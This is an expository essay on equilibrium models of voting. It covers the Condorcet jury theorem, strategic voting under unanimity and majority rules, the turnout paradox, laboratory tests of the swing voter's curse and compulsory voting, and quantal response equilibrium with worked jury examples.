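# Mistakes and the cost of deliberation in equilibrium models of voting

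## Voting games and what exact equilibrium predicts

In a game-theoretic model of voting, each voter chooses a strategy, and a voting mechanism such as majority or unanimity turns the votes into a group decision. The standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no voter gains by changing only their own. In an exact equilibrium, voters make no mistakes. They know the rules and the odds, draw the right conclusions from how others behave, and find their best option without effort.

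Real voters make mistakes, misread what other people's votes reveal, and often find the best choice too much work to compute. Economists and political scientists have built models of bounded rationality to account for these limits. Much of the work of finding the best choice is deliberation, which here means a voter's own thinking, computing or information gathering, not discussion among voters before the vote.

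Most of the evidence on these models comes from two games. In the jury game, voters who want the same thing each hold part of the evidence about which of two options is right. In the turnout game, supporters of rival candidates decide whether voting is worth the trouble. Both games depend on whether a vote is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome given how everyone else voted. A voter who cares only about the outcome should choose as though their vote were pivotal, because their choice doesn't affect the outcome in any other case.

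### The jury game and Condorcet's theorem

A defendant is guilty or innocent, with equal prior probability. Each of $n$ jurors sees a private signal that points to guilt or to innocence and is correct with probability $p$, where $1/2 < p < 1$. Given the truth, the signals are independent of one another. The jurors vote at the same time, without discussion, and the jury convicts if at least $k$ of them vote to convict. They all want a correct verdict, and in the simplest version they think convicting an innocent defendant is as bad as acquitting a guilty one. A board choosing between two investments has the same problem, provided that one of them is better and each member knows something about which.

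A sincere vote is a vote for the option that looks best on the voter's own information alone. The French mathematician Condorcet analysed majority rule with sincere votes in 1785. The version of his theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that each is right with the same probability $p$, above one half. The probability of a correct majority then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches one. With $p = 0.7$, three jurors are all right with probability 0.343 and exactly two of them are right with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78 percent of the time. With five jurors the figure is 84 percent, and with eleven it is 92 percent. The probability approaches one by the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes in a big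 group settles near $p$, which is more than half.

Both premises are stronger than they look. Jurors who heard the same lying witness tend to be wrong together, even if they never speak to each other. A modeller can restore independence by holding fixed whatever the jurors have in common. But then the second premise, that jurors are right more often than wrong, must hold under every such condition, and it probably fails when the shared evidence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a basic tension in the theorem and rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. The jury game avoids the problem because only the defendant's guilt or innocence links the signals. Its accuracy figures for large groups are therefore somewhat optimistic even if voters make no mistakes.

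### Why a sincere vote can be a mistake

Proofs of the Condorcet jury theorem mostly assumed sincere voting. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that sincere voting by everyone need not be a Nash equilibrium, even when all voters want the same verdict.

Suppose three jurors decide by majority, and each receives a signal that is correct 90 percent of the time if the defendant is guilty and 60 percent of the time if the defendant is innocent. On a guilty signal alone, the odds of guilt are 0.9 to 0.4, so a sincere juror votes to convict. But the vote changes the verdict only if the other two jurors split. If they vote sincerely, they split with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 when the defendant is guilty and 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 when the defendant is innocent. Combining the signal with the split gives odds of 0.9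 × 0.18 = 0.162 for guilt to 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192 for innocence. When the vote matters, the defendant is therefore more likely innocent than guilty, and a juror with a guilty signal does better by voting to acquit.

The effect grows with the size of the group. Each pair of opposed votes multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.09/0.24, so in a group of 21 a ten-ten split among the other voters favours innocence by about 18,000 to one and outweighs any single signal. Acharya and Meirowitz (2014) note in *Sincere Voting in Large Elections* that, in the standard model with many voters, sincere voting is an equilibrium only if signals are equally accurate in both states. Otherwise some people must vote strategically, taking into account how others vote and when their own vote is pivotal.

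Acharya and Meirowitz doubted that people in mass elections vote against their own evidence, and they looked for the assumption behind that prediction. In their model, some voters do not care which option wins, and nobody knows how many. A tie can then also arise because many voters are indifferent and vote more or less at random. With enough voters, this explanation becomes so likely that a tie gives little evidence about which option is better, and there is an equilibrium in which everyone who cares votes sincerely. Any environment without a sincere equilibrium is arbitrarily close to one with a sincere equilibrium.

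The result is weaker than it sounds. It requires some chance, however small, that more than half of the electorate is indifferent. In the proof, indifferent voters also randomise at exactly the rate that makes a tie uninformative, though they have no reason to prefer that rate to any other. The result therefore shows that sincere voting can be an equilibrium in a large election, but not that voters would reach it. It also doesn't cover small groups, so the three-juror calculation still holds.

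### Unanimity and the innocent defendant

Juries that must be unanimous to convict are the most famous application. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analyzed them in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), and the case $p = 0.7$ is a convenient example because experimenters later tested it in the laboratory.

With three jurors and a unanimity rule, a vote is pivotal only if both other jurors vote to convict. If they vote sincerely, both must have guilty signals. A juror with an innocent signal who conditions on being pivotal therefore has two signals for guilt and one against, and the probability of guilt is 0.7. In a jury of six, the count is five to one and the odds of guilt are $(7/3)^4$, or about 30 to 1, so the juror should clearly convict. Sincere voting is therefore not an equilibrium. Nor is it an equilibrium for everyone to convict regardless of signal, because the other votes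 would then carry no information and a juror with an innocent signal should acquit.

The equilibrium in which all jurors use the same strategy, and in which their signals still affect the verdict, lies in between. Jurors with guilty signals always vote to convict. Jurors with innocent signals vote to convict with some probability $\sigma$, at a level that leaves them indifferent. Write $r_G$ for the chance that any one juror votes to convict a guilty defendant and $r_I$ for the same chance with an innocent one:

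$$r_G = p + (1-p)\sigma, \qquad r_I = (1-p) + p\sigma.$$

A juror with an innocent signal is indifferent when the evidence from that signal, combined with the evidence from $n-1$ votes to convict, balances exactly:

$$(1-p)\,r_G^{\,n-1} = p\,r_I^{\,n-1}.$$

The left side is the probability of an innocent signal and $n-1$ convicting votes if the defendant is guilty, the right side the same if innocent. Equal priors and equal error costs cancel out. Let $\rho$ stand for the ratio $r_G/r_I$, which must equal $(p/(1-p))^{1/(n-1)}$. Solving for $\sigma$ gives

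$$\sigma = \frac{p-(1-p)\rho}{p\rho-(1-p)}.$$

For three jurors, $\rho = \sqrt{7/3} = 1.528$ and $\sigma = (0.7 - 0.458)/(1.069 - 0.3) = 0.314$. Each juror then votes to convict an innocent defendant with probability $r_I = 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.314 = 0.52$, and all three do so with probability $0.52^3 = 0.14$. For six jurors, $\rho$ is the fifth root of 7/3, or 1.185, so $\sigma = 0.345/0.529 = 0.65$ and $r_I = 0.756$. The probability of wrongful conviction is then $0.756^6 = 0.19$.

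Majority rule is a simple comparison case because sincere voting is an equilibrium when signals are equally accurate in both states. A jury of three convicts an innocent defendant if at least two jurors receive guilty signals, which happens with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.22. A jury of six needs at least four guilty signals, which happens with probability 0.060 + 0.010 + 0.001 = 0.07. The same formulas give the other entries below, including those for a jury of twelve.

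| Jurors | Chance σ of voting to convict on an innocent signal (unanimity) | Innocent convicted, unanimity | Guilty acquitted, unanimity | Innocent convicted, majority | Guilty acquitted, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 12 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The usual argument for unanimity is that it protects the innocent. Here it does so for a jury of three, but it also acquits half the guilty. With six jurors it no longer protects the innocent, and the probability of a wrongful conviction keeps rising with jury size, towards 0.23. Counting both errors, the unanimous jury of three is wrong 32 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a single juror who follows the signal.

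Strategic voting is not to blame for this, because strategic jurors make fewer errors overall under unanimity than sincere ones do. Three sincere jurors would convict an innocent defendant only 2.7 percent of the time, but they would acquit 66 percent of the guilty, for an overall error rate of 34 percent. With six jurors, the overall rate is 44 percent if they vote sincerely and 34 percent if they vote strategically. However, strategic voting also replaces some acquittals of the guilty with convictions of the innocent, which a legal system might care about.

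The model's predictions depend heavily on two of its features. One is the binary signal, which means no juror can hold evidence of innocence stronger than odds of 7 to 3. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2026), in *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting*, point out that under unanimity the verdict depends on the juror with the weakest evidence of guilt, so it matters how strong evidence of innocence can get. If signals can come close to proving innocence, a juror who receives such a signal will vote to acquit whatever the others' votes imply. John Duggan and César Martinelli showed in 2001 that large unanimous juries then reach the right verdict almost surely.

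The predictions also depend on which equilibrium is chosen. In another equilibrium of the unanimity game, every juror votes to acquit whatever the evidence, since no single juror can then change the verdict. Di Tillio and colleagues report from a companion paper that the bad result for unanimity rests on unstable equilibria, which players tend to move away from after a small disturbance. The wrongful convictions in the table do follow from one equilibrium of one model, but they are a poor basis for judging unanimity in general.

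### The turnout game

In the jury game everyone votes and the difficulty is how. In the turnout game voters know which side they want, and the only decision is whether to vote. The basic rule goes back to Anthony Downs (1957), and William Riker and Peter Ordeshook (1968) gave it the form that most people now use. A citizen votes if

$$\pi B + D \ge C,$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of being pivotal, $B$ the benefit of seeing the preferred side win, $D$ the satisfaction of voting itself, such as a sense of duty, and $C$ the cost in time, travel and attention.

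A voter's chance of being pivotal, $\pi$, depends on how many others vote, and they face the same calculation. Early writers treated $\pi$ as a given number that shrinks as the electorate grows. Merlo and Palfrey (2013) recount in *External Validation of Voter Turnout Models by Concealed Parameter Recovery* that Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal (1983, 1985) were among the theorists who made $\pi$ part of the equilibrium. In the version that Merlo and Palfrey use, party A has $N_A$ supporters and party B has $N_B$. A win is worth 1 to each supporter, a loss 0 and a tie one half. Each voter knows their own cost of voting and the distribution of everyone else's, and the model does not include a sense of duty to vote.

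A member of party A is pivotal in two situations. Without their vote the parties tie, and the vote turns the tie into a win; or A trails by one, and the vote turns a loss into a tie. Each is worth one half, so the citizen votes if the cost is below $\pi_A/2$. If members of the two parties turn out with probabilities $t_A$ and $t_B$, then

$$\pi_A=\sum_{j}\binom{N_A-1}{j}t_A^{\,j}(1-t_A)^{N_A-1-j}\left[\binom{N_B}{j}t_B^{\,j}(1-t_B)^{N_B-j}+\binom{N_B}{j+1}t_B^{\,j+1}(1-t_B)^{N_B-j-1}\right].$$

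The sum runs over the number $j$ of other A supporters who vote, and the bracketed term is the probability that B gets $j$ or $j+1$ votes.

With two supporters on each side, the formula simplifies to $\pi = 1 - t + t^2$. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If nobody else were going to vote, $\pi$ would be 1 and the half of people with costs below 0.5 should vote. But if half the people vote, $\pi$ is only 0.75, and the cutoff drops to 0.375. Turnout equals the cutoff when $t = (1 - t + t^2)/2$, which gives a turnout of 38 percent. At that rate, each voter is pivotal with probability 0.76, and no one wants to change their plan.

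Meir and Ghalme (2025), in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, describe the equilibrium as a single cost threshold equal to the pivot probability (their payoff units absorb the factor of one half). As the electorate grows, the pivot probability falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters if voters expect a dead heat, and exponentially if they expect any margin. For a million voters, it is about 0.0008 in an expected dead heat and around $10^{-90}$ if they expect a 51 to 49 split. In the limit, only people with essentially no cost of voting turn out, and the less popular candidate can win almost surely with more support among them. The low predicted turnout, known as the paradox of voting, conflicts with American presidential elections, where turnout has run between about 52 and 62 percent. A large enough sense of duty, $D$, would close the gap, but then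 the strategic part of the model would explain hardly any of the turnout.

### Four ways to depart from the model

A real voter can depart from these predictions for quite different reasons, and the juror with the innocent signal in the unanimous jury of three is a good test case.

The juror might understand the situation and still sometimes pick the wrong option, through inattention or a passing mood. Such random errors also change what a careful juror ought to do. Suppose the other two jurors would vote sincerely, but each flips that vote one time in four. Each then votes to convict a guilty defendant with probability 0.6 and an innocent one with probability 0.4, so the odds in favor of guilt from being pivotal drop to 2.25 to 1. That is no longer enough to outweigh a signal of innocence, so a careful juror who receives one should acquit.

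Alternatively, the juror may make no slips but wrongly treat the other votes as unrelated to the other jurors' evidence. The juror then infers nothing from being pivotal and votes sincerely every time, with full confidence.

Another juror may find that studying the evidence or doing the algebra above takes too much effort. Once the other jurors play their equilibrium strategies, a juror with an innocent signal does equally well by convicting or acquitting, and so gains nothing by calculating 0.31. This is awkward for the exact theory, which relies on jurors voting with that probability.

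Finally, the juror may follow a rule of thumb, such as "go with your own evidence", without asking what is optimal. Meir and Ghalme place voting models on a range that helps distinguish this case from the others. Some theorists drop the calculation of true pivot probabilities but still require voters' strategies to form an equilibrium. In Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein's 2003 model, for example, voters judge the race from a small sample of other people's choices. Other theorists specify the rule that voters use and do not require equilibrium.

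Voting rates that match the exact equilibrium can also come from other behavior. Suppose that in juries of three, jurors with innocent signals vote to convict 31 percent of the time, as the exact equilibrium predicts. A group in which 38 percent of jurors always vote sincerely and the rest toss a coin would produce the same rate. The two cases differ in how jurors with guilty signals vote. In equilibrium they always vote to convict, while in the mixed group they would do so only 69 percent of the time.

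## The view that exact equilibrium remains a good guide

Many economists accept that voters make mistakes and still use Nash equilibrium to predict what committees and electorates will do. They expect behaviour to shift in the direction the equilibrium predicts when the rules, the information or the mix of voters changes. They also expect the group to be right about as often as the equilibrium implies, though they don't expect it to predict each ballot. Laboratory experiments support the predicted direction of these shifts fairly well. Predictions of how often the group is right are accurate for small committees but were poor in one experiment with larger electorates.

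### How voters could reach equilibrium without computing it

Andrew McLennan proved in 1998 that in a common-interest game, such as the jury game, the best available strategy profile is an equilibrium. If one juror could gain by departing from the voting plan that gives the jury its highest chance of a correct verdict, the jury would be right more often, so that plan wouldn't be the best. The proof needs one more step if all jurors must use the same strategy, because a lone departure breaks that requirement. If one juror could gain by departing, all $n$ jurors could make the same change with some tiny probability. Two jurors would almost never change at once, so the jury would gain about $n$ times what it would gain if only one juror changed with that probability, and the original plan wouldn't be the best.

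It follows that the best equilibrium is at least as accurate as sincere voting. The unanimous jury of six from the earlier example is right 66 percent of the time in the symmetric equilibrium, against 56 percent with sincere voting. *Information Aggregation and Equilibrium Selection in Committees* (Ali, Goeree and colleagues, 2007) describes a better equilibrium, in which two jurors follow their signals, the other four always vote to convict, and the jury is right 70 percent of the time. The jurors would need some way to agree on who does what.

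McLennan's result also suggests how voters who can't calculate pivot probabilities might end up in equilibrium. In a common-interest game, a change in strategy that helps one voter helps everyone. If voters face the same decision many times and keep only the changes that help, the group's accuracy rises until no single voter can improve it, at which point they are in a Nash equilibrium.

This argument has two weak points. First, learning can get stuck. If conviction requires a unanimous vote and every juror votes to acquit, no juror can change the verdict by voting differently, so jurors learn nothing from experimenting. Second, learning requires feedback, and a real jury rarely finds out whether the defendant did it. Experimenters usually tell their subjects the right answer after every round, which makes learning easier in the laboratory.

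### The swing voter's curse

In the 1994 Illinois election, almost a million people voted for governor but abstained on a constitutional amendment that came first on the same ballot. They were already in the voting booth, so the cost of voting is a poor explanation. Feddersen and Pesendorfer offered another in 1996. A voter who has no idea which option is better may share goals with others who do know. If the uninformed vote changes the outcome, it may do so by cancelling an informed vote. Abstaining is then better than guessing, even when voting is free. They called this the swing voter's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to have overestimated the prize.

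The prediction changes if the electorate includes partisans, who vote for option A whatever the facts. With two partisans, A starts two votes ahead, and a single informed voter who knows B is right can't win alone. Uninformed voters should therefore sometimes vote for B to offset the partisans, and more often when there are more partisans. This holds even if A is somewhat more likely to be right, provided enough voters are informed. That case is a good test of the prediction, because a voter who considers only their own evidence would never vote for B.

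Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, ran this test with 56 Princeton students in groups of seven. A die picked one of two jars, and each student drew a ball that revealed the jar with probability one quarter and otherwise carried no information. The students then voted for a jar or abstained. Everyone in the group, including those who abstained, earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong. In some rounds a computer added two or four votes for jar A, and the students knew this. Informed students always voted for the right jar. The table shows what the uninformed students did, in percent.

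| Chance that A is right | Partisan votes for A | Voted for B: predicted | Voted for B: observed | Abstained: predicted | Abstained: observed | Voted for A: observed (predicted 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 100 | 91 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 36 | 43 | 64 | 51 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 76 | 77 | 24 | 19 | 4 |
| 5/9 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 100 | 73 | 20 |
| 5/9 | 2 | 33 | 30 | 67 | 63 | 6 |
| 5/9 | 4 | 73 | 58 | 27 | 38 | 4 |

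The students responded strongly to the number of partisans, whereas voters who ignored one another would respond only to the odds. They also changed their behaviour as soon as the number of partisans changed, which slow trial and error can't explain. The naive theory does best where A was more likely to be right and there were no partisans, since a fifth of the uninformed votes there went to A. Most of those votes came from one of the two sessions, where the rate was 30 percent, compared with 10 percent in the other.

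Equilibrium matches the students' average behavior more closely than their individual behavior. In equilibrium, every uninformed voter votes to offset the partisans with the same probability. In the laboratory, some students abstained regardless of the number of partisans, some always voted for B when there were any partisans, and others switched back and forth.

Group decisions were mostly as accurate as predicted, and nearly always right when at least three members were informed. Groups fell most clearly short of the prediction when there were no partisans and one member was informed. That member should have decided the outcome alone, but the group was right only 87.5 percent of the time when the jars were equally likely and 75 percent when A was favoured, because uninformed students voted when they should have abstained.

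That kind of error does more damage in a bigger group. In *Information and Pivotal Voter Models in Large Laboratory Elections*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2007) repeated their test at New York University with 17 or 21 voters and zero, six or twelve partisan votes. Without partisans, uninformed students again mostly abstained (83 to 88 percent of the time), and the groups were right in 98 to 100 percent of elections. As the number of partisans increased, uninformed students again voted for B more often. With twelve partisan votes, the groups were right only 39 percent of the time when the jars were equally likely and 69 percent when A was favoured. Equilibrium play would have been right more than 90 percent of the time in both cases.

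The voting rates explain why. With 21 voters, about five are informed and 16 are not. In equilibrium, 69 percent of the uninformed vote for B when there are twelve partisans, so if B is right it wins by about 16 votes to 12. In the session with equal odds, only 48 percent voted for B and 21 percent voted for A. B then gets about 13 votes and A about 15, so B usually loses even when it is right. Battaglini and colleagues call the study a successful replication with a slight increase in irrational voting. That fairly describes the direction of behaviour, but a group that is right 39 percent of the time does worse than a coin toss. There were only 20 elections in each condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

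The theory doesn't depend on voters being either fully informed or ignorant. McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, lets the quality of people's information vary continuously. In his equilibrium, the worst-informed voters abstain in deference to the better informed, but people with moderate expertise keep voting however many experts there are. Turnout stays at realistic levels, such as 50 to 60 percent.

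### Compulsory and voluntary voting

Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2014), in *Compulsory versus Voluntary Voting*, tested whether people adapt to the rules on abstention. As in the earlier three-juror example, signals were right 90 percent of the time when the jar was red and 60 percent when it was blue. Groups of nine students decided by majority which jar they had, and each student earned a dollar if the group was right. If everyone votes sincerely, a four-four split among the other voters favours the blue jar by about 50 to 1, so someone with a red signal should vote blue.

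When voting is compulsory, 15.6 percent of people with red signals vote blue in equilibrium. A tie then implies more red signals than blue ones, by just enough to make the other people with red signals willing to vote red. When people may abstain, there is an equilibrium in which some people with red signals abstain and everyone who votes does so sincerely. In a third treatment, people who voted gave up a random bonus of up to ten cents, which should reduce turnout among people with either signal. The table gives the predicted and then the observed percentages.

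| | Compulsory | Voluntary, free | Voluntary, costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-signal voters who voted blue | 16 / 10 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 4 |
| Blue-signal voters who voted red | 0 / 2 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 4 |
| Participation with a red signal | – | 54 / 71 | 27 / 41 |
| Participation with a blue signal | – | 100 / 94 | 55 / 70 |
| Group correct | 90 / 86 | 93 / 90 | 85 / 84 |

Nearly every difference goes in the predicted direction, but participation is higher than predicted in three cases out of four. Bhattacharya and colleagues also fitted two models that add random error to equilibrium, and neither described the behaviour much better than Nash equilibrium did. The evidence on sincerity is less firm. The gap between compulsory and costly voting is clearly significant, but the gap between compulsory and free voluntary voting is only marginally significant over all 20 rounds.

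The three systems produced almost the same accuracy, and over all rounds the differences were not statistically significant. The authors suggest that this is why compulsory and voluntary voting coexist in the real world, because voters adapt to whichever they have. But accuracy is a weak test of equilibrium here, since groups voting sincerely under compulsion would have been right 87 percent of the time, only four points below equilibrium. The observed rate was 86 percent, and the breakdown by jar also looks more like sincere voting. Groups with a blue jar were right 73 percent of the time, which matches sincere voting, while equilibrium implies 85 percent. Some of the shortfall from equilibrium was probably bad luck, since the rates at which the students actually voted imply about 80 percent for the blue jar.

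Even large errors about individual behaviour would barely change a forecast of group accuracy, so they matter little to someone who only wants that forecast. For the same reason, a good forecast of group accuracy is weak evidence about how people vote.

Students learned somewhat. In the costly treatment, participation with a red signal fell from 44 percent in the first ten rounds to 38 percent in the last ten, and with a blue signal from 72 to 67 percent, but both rates were still well above equilibrium. Insincere voting under compulsion barely changed. In the compulsory equilibrium, a vote decides the outcome in about one round in eight, so a student's vote would make a difference in only two or three of the 20 rounds. Learning from experience is slow at that rate, and it would be far slower in a national election.

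### Discussion and the order of voting

Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in a jury experiment, and varied whether the members had the same interests. Without discussion, outcomes differed between the rules in the directions that equilibrium theory predicts. When members could talk before voting, the differences between rules shrank and the groups became more accurate. Subjects mostly shared their signals openly.

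We would expect this of voters with a common interest, who have no reason to hide evidence from one another. Once everyone knows all the signals, they agree on the best option, and most voting rules will select it. But this limits how well the simpler models apply to real committees, which usually talk. An equilibrium calculated for voters who don't talk would exaggerate how much the choice of rule matters.

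Ali and colleagues studied the order of voting under unanimity. Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione showed in 2000 that the symmetric equilibrium for simultaneous voting is also an equilibrium when people vote in sequence, though one might expect later voters to follow earlier ones. A strategic juror voting in secret already assumes that everyone else votes to convict, so seeing earlier jurors do so provides no new information.

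The experiment had committees of three and six, with signals that were right about 70 percent of the time. Some committees kept the same members for 30 decisions, and others reshuffled after each one. Part of the data for simultaneous voting came from an earlier jury experiment by Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Palfrey. In equilibrium, a juror with an innocent signal votes to convict about 32 percent of the time in a committee of three and 66 percent in a committee of six. With sequential voting, counting only votes cast before anyone had voted to acquit, the observed rates were 39 and 62 percent in reshuffled committees and 44 and 50 percent in permanent ones. The rate rises with committee size in both kinds of committee, as it does under simultaneous voting, though less steeply than predicted.

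Order did make some difference to the verdicts. Six-person committees voting in sequence acquitted the innocent 87 percent of the time, compared with at least 97 percent for those voting simultaneously, but they also convicted more of the guilty. Some later voters with innocent signals may have followed earlier votes to convict. The researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, because decisions by the same people are not independent.

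### What the agreement does not establish

Votes that fit the equilibrium can come from people who reason quite differently, as with the mixed group of sincere and coin-tossing jurors. A successful prediction therefore doesn't show that voters have correct beliefs about one another, or that they choose their best option given those beliefs.

The compulsory voting experiment is open to this objection. On its own, a red signal means a 69 percent chance that the jar is red, and a blue signal an 86 percent chance that it is blue. Voters who never think about being pivotal, but are less confident when they see red, would abstain more often with a red signal if they could, and would sometimes vote blue if they had to vote. This matches the direction of every difference between red and blue signals in the compulsory and free voluntary treatments.

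These voters would not explain the swing voter results, since their confidence wouldn't depend on the number of partisans. A habit of evening up the vote would explain them. Someone who thinks it unfair that a computer adds votes for A might vote for B to compensate, and would do so more often when the computer adds more votes. Both this voter and the strategic one can adjust quickly, so the quick changes in behaviour don't distinguish them.

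A different version of the experiment could separate these two explanations. It would keep the partisans and let A be right with probability 5/9, but make it very unlikely that anyone is informed. Offsetting the partisans would then mostly lower the chance of being right from 56 percent to 50 percent, so strategic voters should almost stop doing it, while people who just dislike the imbalance would continue. If experienced subjects still voted for B as often as before, that would be strong evidence against the view that they respond to strategic incentives.

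Systematic errors that persist with practice would also count against this view, especially if they make groups much less accurate than predicted. Participation errors don't always go in the same direction. Bhattacharya and colleagues found too much voting, whereas Rebecca Morton and Jean-Robert Tyran (2011) found that people with weaker information sometimes abstained more than they should have. The collapse in accuracy with twelve partisans is the most serious evidence so far, but groups played only ten rounds with each combination of size and number of partisans. If the collapse lasted a hundred rounds, the claim about group outcomes would fail for electorates of that kind, even if uninformed voters still moved in the predicted direction.

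## The view that random errors belong inside the equilibrium

Some of the uninformed students in the swing voter experiments voted for the wrong jar, and some voted when they should have abstained. An exact equilibrium gives those choices zero probability and assumes that the other voters plan as if nobody makes mistakes. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players choose better options more often than worse ones, and they correctly anticipate one another's error rates.

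The idea that error depends on what is at stake comes from psychology. People asked which of two lights is brighter are seldom wrong when the difference is large, but do little better than guessing when it is tiny. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied the same idea to games, replacing brightness with expected payoff. Experimenters have since fitted quantal response equilibrium to jury votes and turnout, among other things.

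### The choice rule and the fixed point

Most applications use the logit formula. If two options have expected payoffs $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, a player chooses option 1 with probability

$$\Pr(1)=\frac{e^{\lambda\pi_1}}{e^{\lambda\pi_1}+e^{\lambda\pi_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(\pi_1-\pi_2)}}.$$

Only the gap between the payoffs matters, and $\lambda$, the player's precision, sets how sharply the player responds to it. With $\lambda = 10$, a player chooses the better option 73 percent of the time when it is better by 0.1, 88 percent when by 0.2, and 99 percent when by 0.5. Since $\lambda$ is measured per unit of payoff, a value of 10 with payoffs in dollars is the same precision as 0.1 with payoffs in cents, and an estimate of $\lambda$ means little unless the stakes are also reported.

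In a game, each player's expected payoffs depend on how often the others make each choice. A set of choice probabilities is a QRE if the formula returns those same probabilities when we put in the expected payoffs that follow from them. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, describe such a probability as a stochastic best response to itself, just as a symmetric Nash strategy is a best response to itself. At least one QRE always exists, because the choice probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs.

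At $\lambda = 0$, players ignore payoffs and choose every option equally often. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, errors disappear and QREs approach Nash equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that QREs approach only some of the Nash equilibria, and that the logit form selects a single one in almost every game.

Between these limits, a QRE can be far from any Nash equilibrium, because each player's errors change the other players' payoffs and therefore their behaviour. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, mention the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a claim and the lower claim earns a bonus. In the Nash equilibrium, both players name the lowest possible claim. For some payoffs, the logit equilibrium puts nearly all the probability on claims at the top of the range.

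*Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extends the theory to games with several moves. It treats each decision point as a separate player, so people foresee errors at later points, including their own. Predictions therefore depend on how a choice is laid out. If $\lambda = 0$, a voter who picks from A, B and abstention in one step abstains a third of the time, but a voter who first decides whether to vote, and then for whom, abstains half the time. Most refinements of exact equilibrium treat these as the same game. McKelvey and Palfrey found that laboratory subjects respond to differences in layout as the theory predicts. The modeller still has to decide which layout describes a real voter, perhaps with little evidence.

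### Three jurors who make mistakes

The earlier jury of three decides by majority, and each juror's signal is right 70 percent of the time. Each juror's payoff is −0.5 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Without voting errors, the jury is right 78.4 percent of the time.

Now suppose that each juror follows their signal with probability $s$ and votes against it otherwise. The chance that a juror votes correctly is

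$$g = 0.7s + 0.3(1-s) = 0.3 + 0.4s.$$

The other two jurors split with probability $2g(1-g)$. The split is equally likely whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, so it gives no evidence, and the signal is still right 70 percent of the time. In those cases, following the signal rather than opposing it raises the chance of a correct verdict by 0.4, and a correct verdict saves 0.5. The gain from following the signal is therefore $2g(1-g) \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.4g(1-g)$, and the QRE solves

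$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4\lambda g(1-g)}}.$$

When $\lambda = 10$ and the other jurors toss coins, $g$ is 0.5, the gain is 0.1, and the formula gives $s = 0.731$. But if everyone follows their signal with that probability, $g$ is 0.592, the gain falls to 0.0966, and $s$ falls to 0.724. After a few more rounds of this calculation, $s$ settles at 0.725.

| λ | Follows signal (s) | Juror votes correctly (g) | Gain from following signal | Group correct |
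|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.099 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.097 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.092 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.085 | 0.78 |
| ∞ | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.084 | 0.784 |

Jurors with $\lambda = 10$ make many errors because so little depends on each vote. A juror with the same $\lambda$ who decided the case alone would gain 0.2 by following the signal, would follow it 88 percent of the time, and would be right 65 percent of the time, slightly more often than the jury of three. Adding jurors adds evidence but makes each vote less likely to matter, and the balance between these effects becomes important when the electorate is large.

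The result also depends on the jurors anticipating each other's errors. A juror who believed that the other two never made errors would expect a gain of only 0.084 and would follow the signal 70 percent of the time. But the others' errors make splits more common, which gives each juror a little more reason to take care. The difference is small here but can be large under other rules.

Errors also eliminate a bad equilibrium. If all three jurors vote to convict regardless of their signals, no juror can change the verdict, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it is not close to any logit QRE in which the jurors behave alike. Suppose jurors usually voted to convict even with innocent signals. A juror's vote changes the verdict only when the other two split, and a split would be more likely when the defendant is innocent, because jurors with innocent signals acquit more often. A juror with an innocent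 signal would therefore do better by acquitting, and by the logit formula would do so more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption.

### What the noise stands for

A juror who votes against their signal may have made a mistake, or may be correctly weighing private reasons that the model leaves out, such as unease about convicting anyone. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, note that economists more often take the second view, in which choices look random only to an outsider.

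In the private-reasons reading, each option's payoff includes a random shock that only the player sees, and the player chooses the option with the higher total payoff. McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) showed in *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* that QRE is equivalent to an equilibrium of a game with such shocks. The logit formula follows exactly if the shocks are independent draws from an extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. For the jurors with $\lambda = 10$, the difference between the two shocks has a standard deviation of about 0.18, nearly twice the gain from following the signal, and the shocks outweigh that gain 28 percent of the time.

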